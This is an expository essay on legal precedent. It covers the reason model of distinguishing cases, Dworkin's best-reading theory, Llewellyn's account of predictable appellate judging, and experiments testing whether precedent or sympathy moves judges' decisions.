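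Suppose the court uses this freedom. In a case with p1, d1 and d3, it rules for the hotel because the guest refused a locker, and so ranks d3 above p1. The hotel must now win any later case in which the guest refused a locker and has neither p2 nor p3 on her side. This settles eight more cases, so the two decisions together settle 24 of the 64. A guest who refused a locker but can show that the hotel knew of earlier thefts may still win or lose. According to Mullins, a court that distinguishes a precedent avoids following it once but adds a ranking that later courts must respect.

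The ranking also explains Raz's conditions. After the locker decision, a lawyer could restate the rule of the lobby case as "A guest wins if the thief struck while she was registering, unless she had refused a locker". That rule covers the same sixteen cases as the ranking. Horty proves that, in general, the two approaches permit the same decisions. A court has to keep the old result because a reversal would contradict the old ranking, and it may add an exception only for a factor that the old ranking left out. This is a better reason for the conditions than simply claiming that courts have always worked this way. It also excludes the rule about Mondays, since the day of the week does not favor either parent's decision.

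The model does not measure how strong a new factor is. A weak point in the hotel's favor, such as the guest arriving an hour before check-in time, frees the court just as a refused locker does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a stricter test in its discussion of Lamond's view. The court would have to treat the earlier decision as correct, and then ask whether the new fact makes a better case against that result than the earlier facts did on their own. If the new fact raises no special considerations, the court must follow the precedent. Alexander doubts that people can generally make such comparisons. If he is right, only the weaker limit remains, that a court must have some new factor to cite and must accept the ranking that results.

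### Rewriting the earlier court's reason

Judges can also avoid a precedent by changing their account of why the earlier court decided as it did. On the reason model, a guest who registers at a hotel with no history of theft must win. But the court could say that the lobby case rested on two facts together, registration and the hotel's knowledge of earlier thefts. With p1 and p2 as the combined reason, the precedent settles eight cases instead of sixteen, and the court is free to rule against her.

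Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation and quotes Llewellyn's account of the strict reading as an early description of it. English judges have done it too. Under the old doctrine of common employment, an employer did not have to compensate a worker for an injury caused by a fellow worker. Before the doctrine was abolished, the House of Lords avoided applying it by reading the older cases as limited to workers engaged in the same activity.

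Mullins proves that if courts reinterpret every precedent as narrowly as its facts allow, the reason model collapses into the result model. In the hotel example, the precedent then settles eight cases instead of sixteen. Llewellyn's strict reader can therefore remove whatever force a court's stated reasons have. But she cannot reduce the number below eight, because she must still accept the old result on the old facts and in every case at least as strong for the guest.

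Scholars disagree about whether a court may rewrite an earlier court's reason. Horty treats this as overruling under another name. Richard Re, an American law professor, accepts narrow readings only where the precedent is ambiguous. Lamond thinks that for most purposes it does not matter whether we call the practice distinguishing or reinterpretation. Mullins takes a middle position, calling it a constrained kind of overruling. When a court distinguishes the lobby case because of the locker, it adds to the ranking of reasons. When it rewrites the lobby court's reason, it removes the ranking of registration alone above an unattended bag, though it leaves the guest's win in place.

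This matters for trial judges, who cannot overrule a higher court. If Mullins is right, a trial judge may distinguish a clear precedent without special permission, because the higher court had authority only over the facts before it. To rewrite the higher court's reason, she would need to have been given that power. Some English writers believe that courts have this power.

Mullins concedes that courts seldom state their reasons clearly, and he suggests that the wording may constrain courts informally rather than formally. Once a series of later courts has cited the lobby case for the point about registration, a judge will find it harder to claim that the case was about earlier thefts. That is plausible, but it means that much of a precedent's force depends on how later judges have treated it, which the first court could not control.

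### The realist reply

Everything so far assumes a list of factors. Mullins acknowledges that the model takes the facts and the court's reason as given, but the realists located much of the uncertainty there. *Legal Realism and ‘Working’ Rules* reports that Jerome Frank stressed the judge's power to characterize the facts and to choose which of them are legally significant. It also reports a complaint by the contemporary legal theorist Hanoch Dagan that Hart "domesticated" the problem. Hart wrote mostly about whether a given rule applies at its edges, as with the toy car in the park, while the realists thought the harder question was which rule to apply. The article rejects Dagan's charge because it finds a tension between two of the realists' explanations of what guides judges.

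Horty's family example shows how much the list of factors matters. If we count unfinished homework as a factor against staying up, Max's case contains a new factor, and Jack may refuse him. Suppose instead that we count finished homework as a factor in favor of staying up and give unfinished homework no weight of its own. Emma's case had that factor and Max's does not, but Jo did not rely on it. Nothing new counts against Max, so Jack must let him stay up to watch television. Whether Jack may refuse therefore depends on how we list the homework, even though the children have done the same things in both versions.

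Counting the absence of every favorable fact as a factor for the other side does not always avoid this problem, as Mullins explains. If a company bribes a rival's employee to obtain a trade secret, the bribe is a factor against it. But not bribing anyone is not a factor in a company's favor, since people are not supposed to bribe. The absence of a fact also differs from a lack of evidence about it. If nobody asked whether Max had done his homework, Jack would have to decide whether to treat it as undone.

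The level of description also matters, as it did for the jar of belladonna. Suppose the lobby court had described d1 as "the guest was careless" and ranked registration above carelessness. If a later court thinks that refusing a locker is also careless, then d3 is not new, and the guest must win. If the factors are instead an unwatched bag and a refused locker, d3 is new, and the court is free. Ilaria Canavotto and Horty showed more generally that some cases are settled when the model uses broader, intermediate factors but open when it uses only basic ones, and that the reverse also happens. Bench-Capon discusses this result in *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*. His solution is to let intermediate factors explain decisions but not settle them. That is a sensible rule for a computer model, but judges have not adopted it, and their opinions often use words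 like "careless" and "dangerous".

Cardozo and Bartlett could both have used the reason model, each with his own description of what the poison and the scaffold had in common. The model would show whether either judge's reasoning was consistent, but it would give no basis for choosing between them, because they disagreed about what to put into it.

The realist reply is strong, but it does not leave courts completely free, because lawyers agree about many factors. Nobody thinks that the color of the suitcase helps either side, and a judge who distinguished a case on that basis would be drawing what Llewellyn himself classed as a distinction without a difference. A judge who has described refusing a locker as carelessness in one case will also find it awkward to treat it as something else in the next. Once the judges have agreed on a list of factors, the arithmetic excludes some results, whatever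 they think of the lobby case. Where they have not agreed, it can only identify which part of the list they dispute.

### Dworkin's best reading

Hart thought that where the law has open texture, the judge has discretion. In his example, a legislature orders an industry to charge a "fair rate". Some rates are plainly too high or too low, but he thought that several rates between them could be reasonable compromises between competing interests, with none uniquely correct. Ronald Dworkin, who succeeded Hart at Oxford, rejected this account. He thought a judge with a hard case still has a duty to find the answer that the existing law supports, even when no rule states it. In a 1975 article, *Hard Cases*, he imagined a judge called Hercules, with superhuman skill and patience, who could work out a theory of the whole law.

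On this approach, the judge looks for principles that both fit the past decisions and justify them morally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later court is bound by the set of principles that best fits and justifies all the past results taken together. This accounts naturally for distinguishing, since a precedent does not control a new case if the principle behind it does not reach that far. It also explains why judges discuss their reasons at length and take little care over the exact wording of a rule.

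Three principles might explain the lobby, cloakroom and parking lot decisions in the earlier hotel example, in which only the owner of the car lost.

| A business must pay when | Lobby | Cloakroom | Parking lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had taken control of the property | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Its own arrangements kept the customer from protecting the property | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| It could have prevented the theft more cheaply than the customer | Fits | Fits | Fits |

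The control principle fits worst, because nobody on the hotel's staff touched the suitcase. Dworkin allowed his judge to treat some past decisions as mistakes. She could therefore still adopt the control principle if she thought it much fairer than the others, but she would need a good reason to reject the lobby case as a mistake.

The other two principles fit all three decisions but can lead to different results in new cases. Suppose a guest falls asleep in a lobby armchair, and a thief takes her bag while the hotel's security desk is empty. The hotel's arrangements did not keep her from protecting the bag, so she loses under the second principle. If the hotel could easily have had someone at the desk, she may well win under the third. Because both principles fit the earlier decisions, the judge must ask which is the better justification. A judge who thinks people should pay only for harm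 that is fairly their own doing may prefer the second, and one who thinks the law should keep losses low may prefer the third.

The main objection to Dworkin is that nothing guarantees a single best reading at this point. Fit and justification are different qualities, and he gave no scale for trading one against the other. The moral values behind a justification may also have no common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that opposing arguments can be legally equal, or that the considerations can be impossible to rank rationally. In such a case either outcome would be lawful, and a court that chooses one changes the law without making an error.

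Dworkin replied that disagreement does not prove that there is no right answer, and that true ties would be rare in a legal system with a great many decisions to fit. He was right about disagreement, since people argue for years about questions that have answers, and a larger body of cases does eliminate more principles. Opposite rulings in different legal systems do not refute him either. Some systems let parents recover the cost of raising a healthy child born after a surgeon's careless sterilization, and others do not, but each ruling may be correct within its own system's doctrine.

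But a larger body of cases rules out only the principles that do not fit it. The choice among the rest depends on the judge's moral views, and Dworkin's test has the same difficulty as Llewellyn's requirement that a court serve the good sense of the situation. Under Dworkin's test, a conscientious judge knows what to look for and may not stop at the first reading that suits her, but two judges can both comply and rule differently about the sleeping guest.

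Precedents would also reach too far if their justifications were binding too. A court that saw the same principle at work in a different kind of dispute would have to apply it there, and so would be bound by every good analogy. In legal practice, a court must follow or distinguish a case only if the new facts fall within its holding, and courts usually treat analogies as arguments that they may accept or reject. Capps's view is more moderate, since it gives analogies weight without making them binding.

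## What makes a court's choice predictable, on Llewellyn's account

Suppose the guest who fell asleep in the lobby sues, and the hotel's lawyer must advise whether to settle. Two principles fit the earlier decisions, and they may lead to opposite results. Llewellyn thought the lawyer could usually predict which way the judges would go. In the 1950 article, he wrote that a distinction always "technically available" to a court may be "psychologically or sociologically unavailable". If a thief took another suitcase, a court could confine the lobby case to its facts, but judges with ordinary training and habits would hardly consider doing so.

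Llewellyn therefore rejected the idea that judges decide as they please. According to Cohen, he thought some of his fellow realists had shown that logic alone does not steer a court and then wrongly inferred that nothing else does. Llewellyn did not promise certainty. He wanted appeals to be at least as foreseeable as a "good business risk", according to *The "Reckonability" of Appeals* (Slesser, Ilsley and Kelly, 1963), in which one English and two Canadian judges comment on his book.

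### The fourteen steadying factors

In *The Common Law Tradition*, Llewellyn traced the regularity of decisions to fourteen features of American appellate courts. The table groups them by subject but keeps his numbering, as Covell sets it out. Becht notes that Llewellyn followed almost every factor with a "per contra" section on what weakens it, and most of the limits in the last column are Llewellyn's own. The limit on the first factor comes from Slesser and colleagues, who criticize him for never discussing the very different ways in which American lawyers become judges.

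| Group | Factor | Steadying effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and doctrine | 1. Law-conditioned officials | Judges have learned to see disputes as American lawyers do | Some judges win elections and others receive appointments |
| | 2. Legal doctrine | Existing rules and concepts frame every decision | Doctrine often supports either side |
| | 3. Known doctrinal techniques | Judges handle authorities in ways that lawyers recognize | The techniques leave wide leeways |
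| The judges' aims | 4. Responsibility for justice | Judges feel a duty to reach a just result | Justice may conflict with doctrine, and courts differ about what it means |
| | 5. One single right answer | Judges work as if each case had one correct answer | The belief is mistaken and has had unhappy results |
| Record and issues | 7. A frozen record from below | The court cannot take in new facts | Judges sometimes sense facts outside the record and react to them |
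| | 8. Issues limited, sharpened and phrased in advance | Lawyers narrow the dispute before the court sees it | Courts reformulate badly drawn issues |
| Argument | 9. Adversary argument by counsel | Each side points out authorities and consequences | A case may turn on which side has the better lawyer |
| Group decision | 10. Group decision | Several judges tend to be less extreme than one | The judge who prepares the case may have extra influence |
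| | 12. A known bench | Lawyers can study the judges' habits | Membership changes, sometimes quickly |
| Published opinion | 6. An opinion of the court | Judges must state grounds that will guide later cases | An opinion seldom reports how the judges reached the result |
| The office | 11. Judicial security and honesty | Disappointed litigants cannot easily punish a judge | Angry citizens have campaigned to recall judges |
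| | 14. Professional judicial office | The role presses judges to be impartial | Judges' personalities differ greatly |
| The period's style | 13. General period style | Judges of one era share a way of working | Lawyers may misread a change of style |

Some of these factors help a lawyer predict what a court will consider, but not who will win. Because of the frozen record, the hotel's lawyer knows that the judges will accept that nobody was at the security desk, but both sides can argue from that fact. The known bench is more useful to her for predicting the outcome. If three of the five judges recently made a shopkeeper pay for a theft that he could cheaply have prevented, she should expect the guest to win.

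In *A Lecture on Appellate Advocacy*, Llewellyn (1962) told Indiana lawyers to study a court long before they had a case in it. He said that the authorities run in seven directions, and that a court chooses among the correct possibilities according to its view of "what is right and decent for the community". Studying the court helps less when it sits in panels, since a lawyer may have to write her brief before she knows which judges will read it. Cotter's *The Steadying Effect of A Known Bench* considers whether the European Union's Court of Justice, which sits in several formations, is a known bench in Llewellyn's sense.

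The fifth factor, judges' belief that a case has one right answer, is surprising because Llewellyn had spent years denying that cases do. But a mistaken belief can still make judges' behavior regular. A judge who thinks there is an answer to find will keep looking for it and will feel uneasy about voting on a whim. But she may also fail to notice that she is choosing.

Becht reports that Llewellyn considered the judicial office itself the most important of the fourteen factors. The office requires judges to look past the two litigants and consider what would be fair for everyone, or "All-of-Us" in Llewellyn's phrase, but it does not require them to be passive. This explains how a judge can have real freedom without feeling free to do as she likes.

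### The Grand and Formal Styles

Llewellyn gave the most space to the thirteenth factor, the way judges of a given period go about their work. The 1950 article identifies two main styles. American courts worked in the Grand Style from about 1820 to 1850 and in the Formal Style from about 1880 to 1910. After 1920 the Grand Style was returning, although opinions still mostly used Formal language.

A Grand Style court welcomes precedents but puts each one through three tests, which Covell quotes from Llewellyn, before accepting it. The judges consider the reputation of whoever wrote the earlier opinion. They check the precedent against principle, meaning a broad generalization that makes sense as well as creating order. They also consider policy, meaning the rule's future consequences. In the Formal Style, judges treat cases as decided by the rules and leave any change to the legislature. They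 use principle to prune away decisions that do not fit, and they write as if their conclusion followed inevitably.

Suppose a rule makes hotels pay for property stolen from their public rooms, and a thief takes a guest's bicycle from a covered porch. A Formal court asks whether a porch is a public room and deduces the result from a definition. If "public room" could be defined to include or exclude porches, the judges must have chosen their definition for a reason they did not state. A Grand court asks why hotels have to pay at all, decides whether that reason covers bicycles on porches, and explains its answer. A lawyer with a later case about a courtyard will learn more from the Grand court's opinion.

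Llewellyn claimed that the more flexible style of judging, the Grand Style, is also the more predictable. According to Covell, he gave three reasons. First, much uncertainty comes from conflict between what the authorities seem to command and what justice seems to require, and a Grand Style court tries to resolve that conflict. Second, fewer answers satisfy both a rule's words and the reason for it than satisfy the words alone. Third, judges who keep improving the rules eventually produce ones that even "mediocre men" can apply in the same way.

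The second reason holds only if the judges agree on why the rule exists. In the case of the sleeping guest, two reasons for the rule fit the earlier decisions, so asking for the reason does not reduce the number of answers. Llewellyn argued persuasively that even a clear rule does not make courts predictable when it gives bad results, because they claim to follow it while finding ways around it. A lawyer who relies on such a rule may lose to a new distinction.

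Rohan mentions reviewers who doubted that work as personal as judging can be sorted into periods. Llewellyn's account gives them some support. In 1950 he wrote that the two styles correspond to two permanent types of person. One loves creating things and sees law as a tool for the general welfare. The other loves order, has seen too much irresponsible innovation, and trusts slowly built institutions to guard against barbarism. Every bench mixes the two. He also conceded that courts in the heyday of the Formal Style greatly expanded the use of injunctions against labor unions and the constitutional guarantee of due process, because they thought the results urgently necessary. Knowing the period's style therefore gives a lawyer only a first guess about how a court will behave.

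### The type of situation and the particular parties

Llewellyn thought a court's sense of the situation mattered even more than its style. This sense concerns the type of dispute, and he contrasted it with the appeal of the particular parties, which he called "fireside" equities. In Rohan's example, a widow sues a railroad. Her poverty may move the judges, but it is not part of the type of situation, which might be an accident at an unguarded crossing.

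In 1950 Llewellyn gave several reasons for judges to focus on the type of situation. The case at hand may not be typical, and the personalities in it make the general problem hard to see. A judge who wants to help one party also tends to look for a way out for that case only, which leads to more and more fine distinctions and to analogies that nobody has thought through. A judge who focuses on the type is more likely to produce a simple rule and to notice when sympathy has misled her.

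For this reason Llewellyn told advocates not to lead with their client's misfortunes. In a passage Becht quotes, he compares the sense of the type of situation to a smooth ocean current that carries a judge along. She does not resent it, because arguing about the right rule is a normal part of her work. He compares a sentimental appeal to an undertow, which she notices and leans against.

In his 1962 lecture, Llewellyn illustrated this with *Jenkins v. Moyse* (1930), where he found neither party appealing. A businessman in financial trouble wanted a loan. New York's usury law capped interest and made usurious loans entirely void, but a corporation could not plead usury. The lender told the man to incorporate and then advanced $25,000 against a note for $40,000 at 6 percent interest. The borrower then sued to have the mortgage declared void.

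The lower courts found that the arrangement evaded the usury law, a view Llewellyn thought reasonable. On the final appeal, new lawyers for the lender argued that the corporation rule helped the people who most needed money, because without it the cap on interest would shut risky borrowers out of the market. New York's highest court accepted this argument and ruled for the lender. In Llewellyn's terms, the lawyers had moved the court's attention from one unpleasant bargain to the needs of borrowers in general.

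### When prediction succeeds

Llewellyn expressed his view of prediction in what he called laws. They are generalizations about the conditions under which a skilled lawyer can foresee a decision, and Becht describes four:

- The law of compatibility applies when a rule fits the sense of the situation. The lawyer can then foresee the result and also the direction in which courts will develop the rule. If hotels must pay because a guest cannot watch her bag while registering, courts will probably extend the rule to guests who are paying their bills at the same desk.
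- The law of incompatibility applies when the rule and the sense conflict. The result then depends on something else, and a prediction is more reliable if the rule is technically well made. Suppose a guest leaves a diamond necklace on a lobby table overnight, and a thief takes it. A loosely worded rule about "belongings" would be easier for the court to escape than one that expressly covers jewelry.
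- The law of the singing reason concerns a rule that carries a sound reason and a clear scope on its face. Such a rule produces regular, predictable and just results all at once. An example might be "A hotel must pay for a bag stolen while its owner is registering, because she cannot watch it then". Llewellyn admitted that such rules are rare.
- The law of fitness and flavor concerns the atmosphere of a court's decisions. A lawyer who absorbs it, and does not merely collect holdings, can predict with reasonable accuracy which results will seem fitting to the judges.

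These laws give no probabilities. To use the first two, a lawyer must also decide whether the rule and the sense agree. Henry Friendly, a federal appellate judge, thought the trouble began with this decision, and Rohan quotes his complaint that "what one judge regards as sense, another often considers nonsense". If the hotel's lawyer and the judges differ about what is sensible, she will apply the wrong law and make the wrong prediction.

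Llewellyn limited his claim about predictability. He told lawyers to find out what a particular court considers sensible, and he warned that where the choice is hard it "continues a chancy one". A lawyer can read the court's recent opinions to learn what its judges tend to find sensible, without having to know what is truly sensible. This defends prediction quite well, but it doesn't help a judge who wants to know how she ought to decide.

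### Motive as part of legal correctness

Llewellyn's 1950 article contains three propositions about how far a court's sense of the situation controls its use of authorities. In the first, he estimates that in about six appeals out of ten the authorities line up almost automatically with that sense. Judges readily see a way to distinguish an unhelpful case, and some sentence in a helpful one seems to them to state the true rule, whether or not the case is really in point. The remaining appeals are harder because the authorities are hard to reconcile with the sensible result or the sense of the situation is itself unclear. By 1960 he was more optimistic. Slesser and colleagues report that he put the share of appeals with a predetermined answer at eight in ten, just below Cardozo's nine.

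The other two propositions are Llewellyn's limits on leeway. A court must use a technique to serve what it sees as good sense, and its leeway grows with the felt need. He concluded that "motive becomes a factor in determining what techniques are correct and right".

On the 1950 account, then, a correct reading must meet a second requirement besides being reached by a method that the profession accepts. The list of sixty-four techniques suggests that an accepted method is enough.

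Judges who don't depart from precedent also need a good motive. Llewellyn wrote that even applying a settled rule literally was no longer correct where the result made no sense, unless the judges honestly felt bound (as Kagan did in *Yates*). He thought it would still have been correct in 1890. A judge who hides behind the words of a rule to avoid thinking is therefore also at fault.

However, the test requires only sincerity. It refers to what the court sees as sense, so an honest but mistaken judge still passes. Llewellyn accepted this and wrote that courts differ where they should differ, in their "divergent sizings up of what is sense". The test rules out bad faith, but when two honest judges disagree, it allows either answer.

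Llewellyn's own example of the labor injunctions shows how much this can permit. The judges who ordered strikers back to work were convinced that the country desperately needed it, and on the third proposition, a strong felt need gave them a wide leeway. Yet Slesser and colleagues call those injunctions notorious injustices and attribute them partly to social prejudice. Under Llewellyn's standard, the judges would be at fault only if they had doubted what they were doing, and prejudiced people seldom doubt their own judgment.

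### Whether the sense of a situation is knowledge

Llewellyn's book contains a different standard that might correct such judges. He quoted Levin Goldschmidt, a German legal historian and commercial lawyer, who wrote that every pattern of facts in common life "carries within itself its appropriate, natural rules, its right law". This immanent law, as Goldschmidt called it, varies with time and place, but people can discover it by reasoning from human nature and the conditions of life. If he was right, a judge who has the sense of a situation knows the rule that fits it, and a prejudiced judge is mistaken about that rule.

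Clark, a federal appellate judge, and Trubek attacked this idea in *The Creative Role of the Judge* (1961). In the passage that Rohan quotes, they insisted that a judge has freedom and must choose between values, and concluded, "There are no immanent laws, easily grasped; no precise rules." They also thought the theory dangerous, because a judge who believes that the facts contain their own solution will feel less responsible for her choice.

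Rohan agreed that they were probably right but thought they had overstated the danger, since the judges who reviewed the book had not been misled. His own objections are more specific, the first being that Llewellyn gave no method for separating relevant facts from fireside ones. In *MacPherson v Buick*, the dissenting judge pointed out that Buick had bought eighty thousand wheels from the same supplier and that none of the others had turned out to contain defective wood. Llewellyn treated this as a fireside equity in Buick's favor. But a manufacturer's safety record surely has some bearing on whether it was careless and on what a sensible rule about inspecting parts would require.

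Rohan also found that "sense" meant different things in different cases. In one New York case, a bank had made an oral contract for a cable transfer of twenty thousand pounds, though a statute required such contracts to be in writing. The court enforced the contract, and Llewellyn approved because the trade normally closed such deals by word of mouth. In another, a dishonest trustee had kept an estate's money in an account labeled "special", and the court held that the bank had no duty to watch such accounts. That ruling also followed banking practice, but Llewellyn thought the court should have made banks more careful. Both of his judgments may be right, but he gave no rule for when a judge should follow a trade's customs and when to correct them. He was a banking lawyer, and his feeling for these cases may be knowledge that a judge without his experience could not share.

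Advocates create a further difficulty, because in any appeal at least one side is trying to make the court see a sense that isn't there, and much of Llewellyn's book teaches lawyers how to do it well. His 1962 lecture describes a man who had brought French and American oil interests together and wanted a commission from both. His lawyers called him an agent for both sides, and he lost, because judges think an agent owes loyalty to one master. Llewellyn believed calling him a broker would have raised his chances from one in twenty to about even. If one word can change the odds that much, judges may be responding to the label as much as to the situation.

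Finally, Rohan doubted that judges who knew about situation sense would agree any more often. Appellate courts decide some cases by four votes to three, and Llewellyn himself disapproved of rulings that other experts thought correct. The New York legislature later restored usury protection to some people who incorporate only to get a loan, so the lawmakers evidently did not share the sense the court had found in *Jenkins*. Llewellyn was more impressed by how seldom judges dissented, which he put at one case in seven, or at most one in four. But judges may also agree because they share a background, as those who granted labor injunctions did.

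Llewellyn warned that his method was not a cure-all and that a court might choose the wrong type of situation. To guard against misleading advocates, he advised judges to picture the actual operations involved, such as who hands what to whom, because these are hard to fake. He also wrote that no rule determines how broadly a court should define a situation, and that judges with any doubt that they understand the whole of it should decide on a narrower ground. This last advice is the most useful, because it limits the harm a mistaken judge can do even if her sense of the situation is only a preference.

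Llewellyn also had an answer to Clark and Trubek on responsibility. He wrote that a court's work with statutes, and equally with cases, is not to find the law but "to do, responsibly, fittingly, intelligently". He agreed with them that judges choose. His position is harder to reconcile with Goldschmidt's view that the lawgiver's highest task was to uncover a law that was already there.

Becht thought that Llewellyn's method did not depend on Goldschmidt. Any judge who believes that people have some useful knowledge of right and wrong could substitute her own ethical theory, and the advice to separate typical facts from accidental ones would still be good. But judges with different theories can separate the facts in the same way and still disagree about the rule, so the hotel's lawyer would again need to know which judges were hearing her case to predict the outcome.

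Cohen offered a defense that does not depend on Goldschmidt's theory. On his reading, Llewellyn needed only the values of a particular culture at a particular time, not ultimate values. A sense of what is fitting is a kind of feeling, and observers can check it against one another's reports, as doctors locate a pain by asking patients where it hurts. The more that qualified people agree, the more accurate the sense. The defense is weakest on who counts as qualified. When Cohen imagined a skeptic asking this, the best answer he could find in Llewellyn was that a person either has some sensitivity to the world and to legal doctrine or has none. If the test of sensitivity is agreement with other sensitive people, a group with a shared prejudice would pass it.

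Cohen proposed a test of prediction that could settle part of the argument and avoid the hindsight in Llewellyn's method. Researchers would put the problem to lawyers first and then compare their answers with the court's. His example was *Palsgraf*, a 1928 New York case in which railroad employees helped a man onto a train, his package of fireworks fell and exploded, and some scales toppled onto a woman farther down the platform. The court ruled against her by four votes to three. Cohen wondered how many lawyers would have seen beforehand that this result was sensible. Experimenters did not put questions of this kind to judges and lawyers until decades later.

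## Experiments on whether precedent moves judges and language models

Cohen's test would have compared lawyers' forecasts with a court's decision. Researchers who later ran laboratory experiments with judges instead gave every judge the same case, but changed one document or one fact for some of them, chosen at random. If judges who read one precedent decided the same way as judges who read the opposite one, the precedent did not affect the outcome, even if their opinions often cited it.

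### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A lower chamber had convicted a man of aiding and abetting war crimes. The tribunal's statute punishes aiding and abetting but does not define it. The judges had briefs from both sides, a statement of agreed facts, the trial judgment, the statute, and one earlier decision of the tribunal's Appeals Chamber. They had to affirm or reverse the conviction and give brief reasons.

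The researchers varied the precedent, which supported either the conviction or, more weakly, an acquittal. They also varied the defendant. Some judges read about a regretful and conciliatory Croat and others about a hateful Serb nationalist, a difference that has no bearing on whether he committed the crime. In a survey, law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the man's character. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the judges' affirmance rates for the two men differed by 45 percent.

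The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character. The judges had responded to what Llewellyn called a fireside equity, which he warned them against. A higher court reading their reasons would have found nothing to correct. Answerability depends on reasons, so it does little to check an influence that the reasons leave out.

Splitting thirty-one judges into four groups left about eight in each, too few to measure anything but a very large effect. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues therefore ran the same appeal with judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany and India in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (2020), and pooled the results with the American ones, for a total of 299 judges. Outside the United States they added a third, stronger precedent.

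| Precedent | Supports | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| For conviction | Affirming | A long decision rejecting the defense's legal argument, on somewhat different facts |
| Weak, for acquittal | Reversing | A decision with a definition of the crime that would clear the defendant, but the court had not discussed it at length and its result did not depend on it |
| Strong, for acquittal | Reversing | A disguised version of the tribunal's real decision in this very case |

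Judges who read the weak precedent for acquittal affirmed the conviction five percentage points less often than those who read the precedent for conviction, and the gap was six points for the strong precedent for acquittal. If precedent had no effect, chance would produce gaps this large about one time in five or six. The defendant's character made a difference of nine points, which chance would produce about one time in seventeen. The Americans from the first experiment make up a tenth of this sample, so part of the nine-point difference repeats the earlier result.

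The researchers also tested whether an irrelevant number affected prison sentences. They explained how to set a sentence using an example of 10, 25 or 40 years, and judges who saw a higher number tended to choose longer sentences. This was the clearest of the three effects.

The American judges affirmed more often when given the precedent for acquittal than when given the precedent for conviction, the opposite of the expected effect. They spent a larger share of their time on the precedent than judges from any other country but one, so they had not skipped it. Every Indian judge who received the strong precedent for acquittal affirmed the conviction. Across all countries, the judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons showed gaps of ten and eleven points, about twice the overall figure, but these gaps could also be due to chance.

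Spamann and colleagues conclude that the effect of precedent is at most not much larger than the effect of bias. Their best estimate is small, but their results are also compatible with a moderate effect, in which precedent multiplies the odds of affirming by four. If 75 judges in 100 affirmed with the strong precedent for acquittal, about 92 would then affirm with the precedent for conviction, and a difference of 17 cases in 100 would matter to a lawyer.

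The experiment's relevance to Llewellyn's argument depends on which precedent a judge received. The weak precedent for acquittal came close to dictum, because the court had not needed its definition to decide the case. A judge who read it and still affirmed may have ignored the law or may have done what the strict doctrine allows, and the experiment's results don't distinguish the two.

The strong precedent leaves no such room. It concerned the same facts, and even a court that confines a case to its facts must follow it when those facts recur. Yet most judges who received it affirmed the conviction. They could defend this only by refusing to follow their own court's earlier decision, as appeal courts sometimes do. The real tribunal had done so when another panel explicitly refuted the decision that the researchers used as the strong precedent. That refutation was the precedent for conviction.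 The experiment shows that judges in this position do not feel bound, but the finding should not be extended to trial judges facing a higher court's ruling. Spamann and colleagues point out that after the US Supreme Court recognized same-sex marriage in 2015, every American court respected the decision, including courts that had ruled the other way. Lower courts face reversal, and everyone understood what the decision meant. Judges who cite a precedent for a new question usually have neither the threat of reversal nor a precedent with a clear meaning for their case. The 2015 decision itself, for example, cited more than a hundred precedents, none directly on point.

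### An auto accident under a rule or a standard

Formal rules are supposed to leave judges less room than open-ended standards. Klerman and Spamann (2022) tested this in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* by giving 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide an ordinary car accident case.

The dispute was about which state's law applied. American courts once followed a simple rule, that the law of the place of the accident governs. Many now apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Suppose two Nebraskans collide in Kansas and one sues the other in a third state. One of the two possible laws caps damages. The old rule selects Kansas law, but under the newer standard a judge may choose Nebraska law because both drivers live there. Klerman and Spamann set the trial in Wyoming or South Dakota, so that the judge had to apply one approach or the other. They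 swapped the roles of Kansas and Nebraska for half the judges and also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

The experiment produced at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. A 2021 draft by Klerman and Spamann had claimed stronger evidence for rules. It also reported the surprising result that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. The judges did not favor the more sympathetic party, whereas sympathy had a large effect on the 31 federal judges in the earlier experiment. That effect may be specific to war crimes cases, or it may be due to the small sample.

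In a summary for a blog on the conflict of laws, Spamann and Klerman (2023) add that the judges leaned somewhat toward plaintiffs under both approaches, and that those who were supposed to apply the newer standard tended to decide as the old rule would have. The second finding fits Llewellyn's account of period style rather well. Judges who are free to weigh a lawsuit's contacts with several states may fall back on the answer that generations of lawyers learned. Their decisions would then be fairly predictable, but not because of the standard they were applying.

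### Ambiguous statutes and situation sense

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, and colleagues treated Llewellyn's idea of situation sense as a psychological hypothesis. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), they asked whether legal training protects judges from reading evidence to suit their own side. They recruited 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. All took a test of cultural values, and the judges were as divided as everyone else about subjects such as climate change and marijuana.

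The participants then interpreted ambiguous statutes. In one problem, they decided whether people who had left water containers in a desert were guilty of littering, and the researchers varied whom the water was meant to help. Members of the public read the statute in line with their cultural values, and law students were only modestly less affected. Cultural values made no difference to the answers of judges and lawyers.

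This is the best experimental support for Llewellyn's claim that training and office have a steadying effect on judges, since judges with opposite politics read the same unclear words in similar ways. But it shows only that politics did little to make their readings less predictable. It doesn't show that the readings were correct, because lawyers could share a mistaken habit of reading as easily as a sound one. The problems were also short, and Spamann and colleagues criticize earlier experiments on judges, including this one, for supplying only a summary of the case and not asking for reasons.

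The war-crimes results can be reconciled with Kahan's. Kahan's judges resisted the influence of their own group's views about a public controversy, while Spamann's judges were swayed by their feelings about one defendant. Llewellyn treated these as separate dangers, and a judge could be good at avoiding one but not the other.

### Language models as formalist judges

In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2023), Spamann and Klöhn gave the original war-crimes appeal to 91 students at elite American law schools. The students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, the reverse of what the 31 judges had done.

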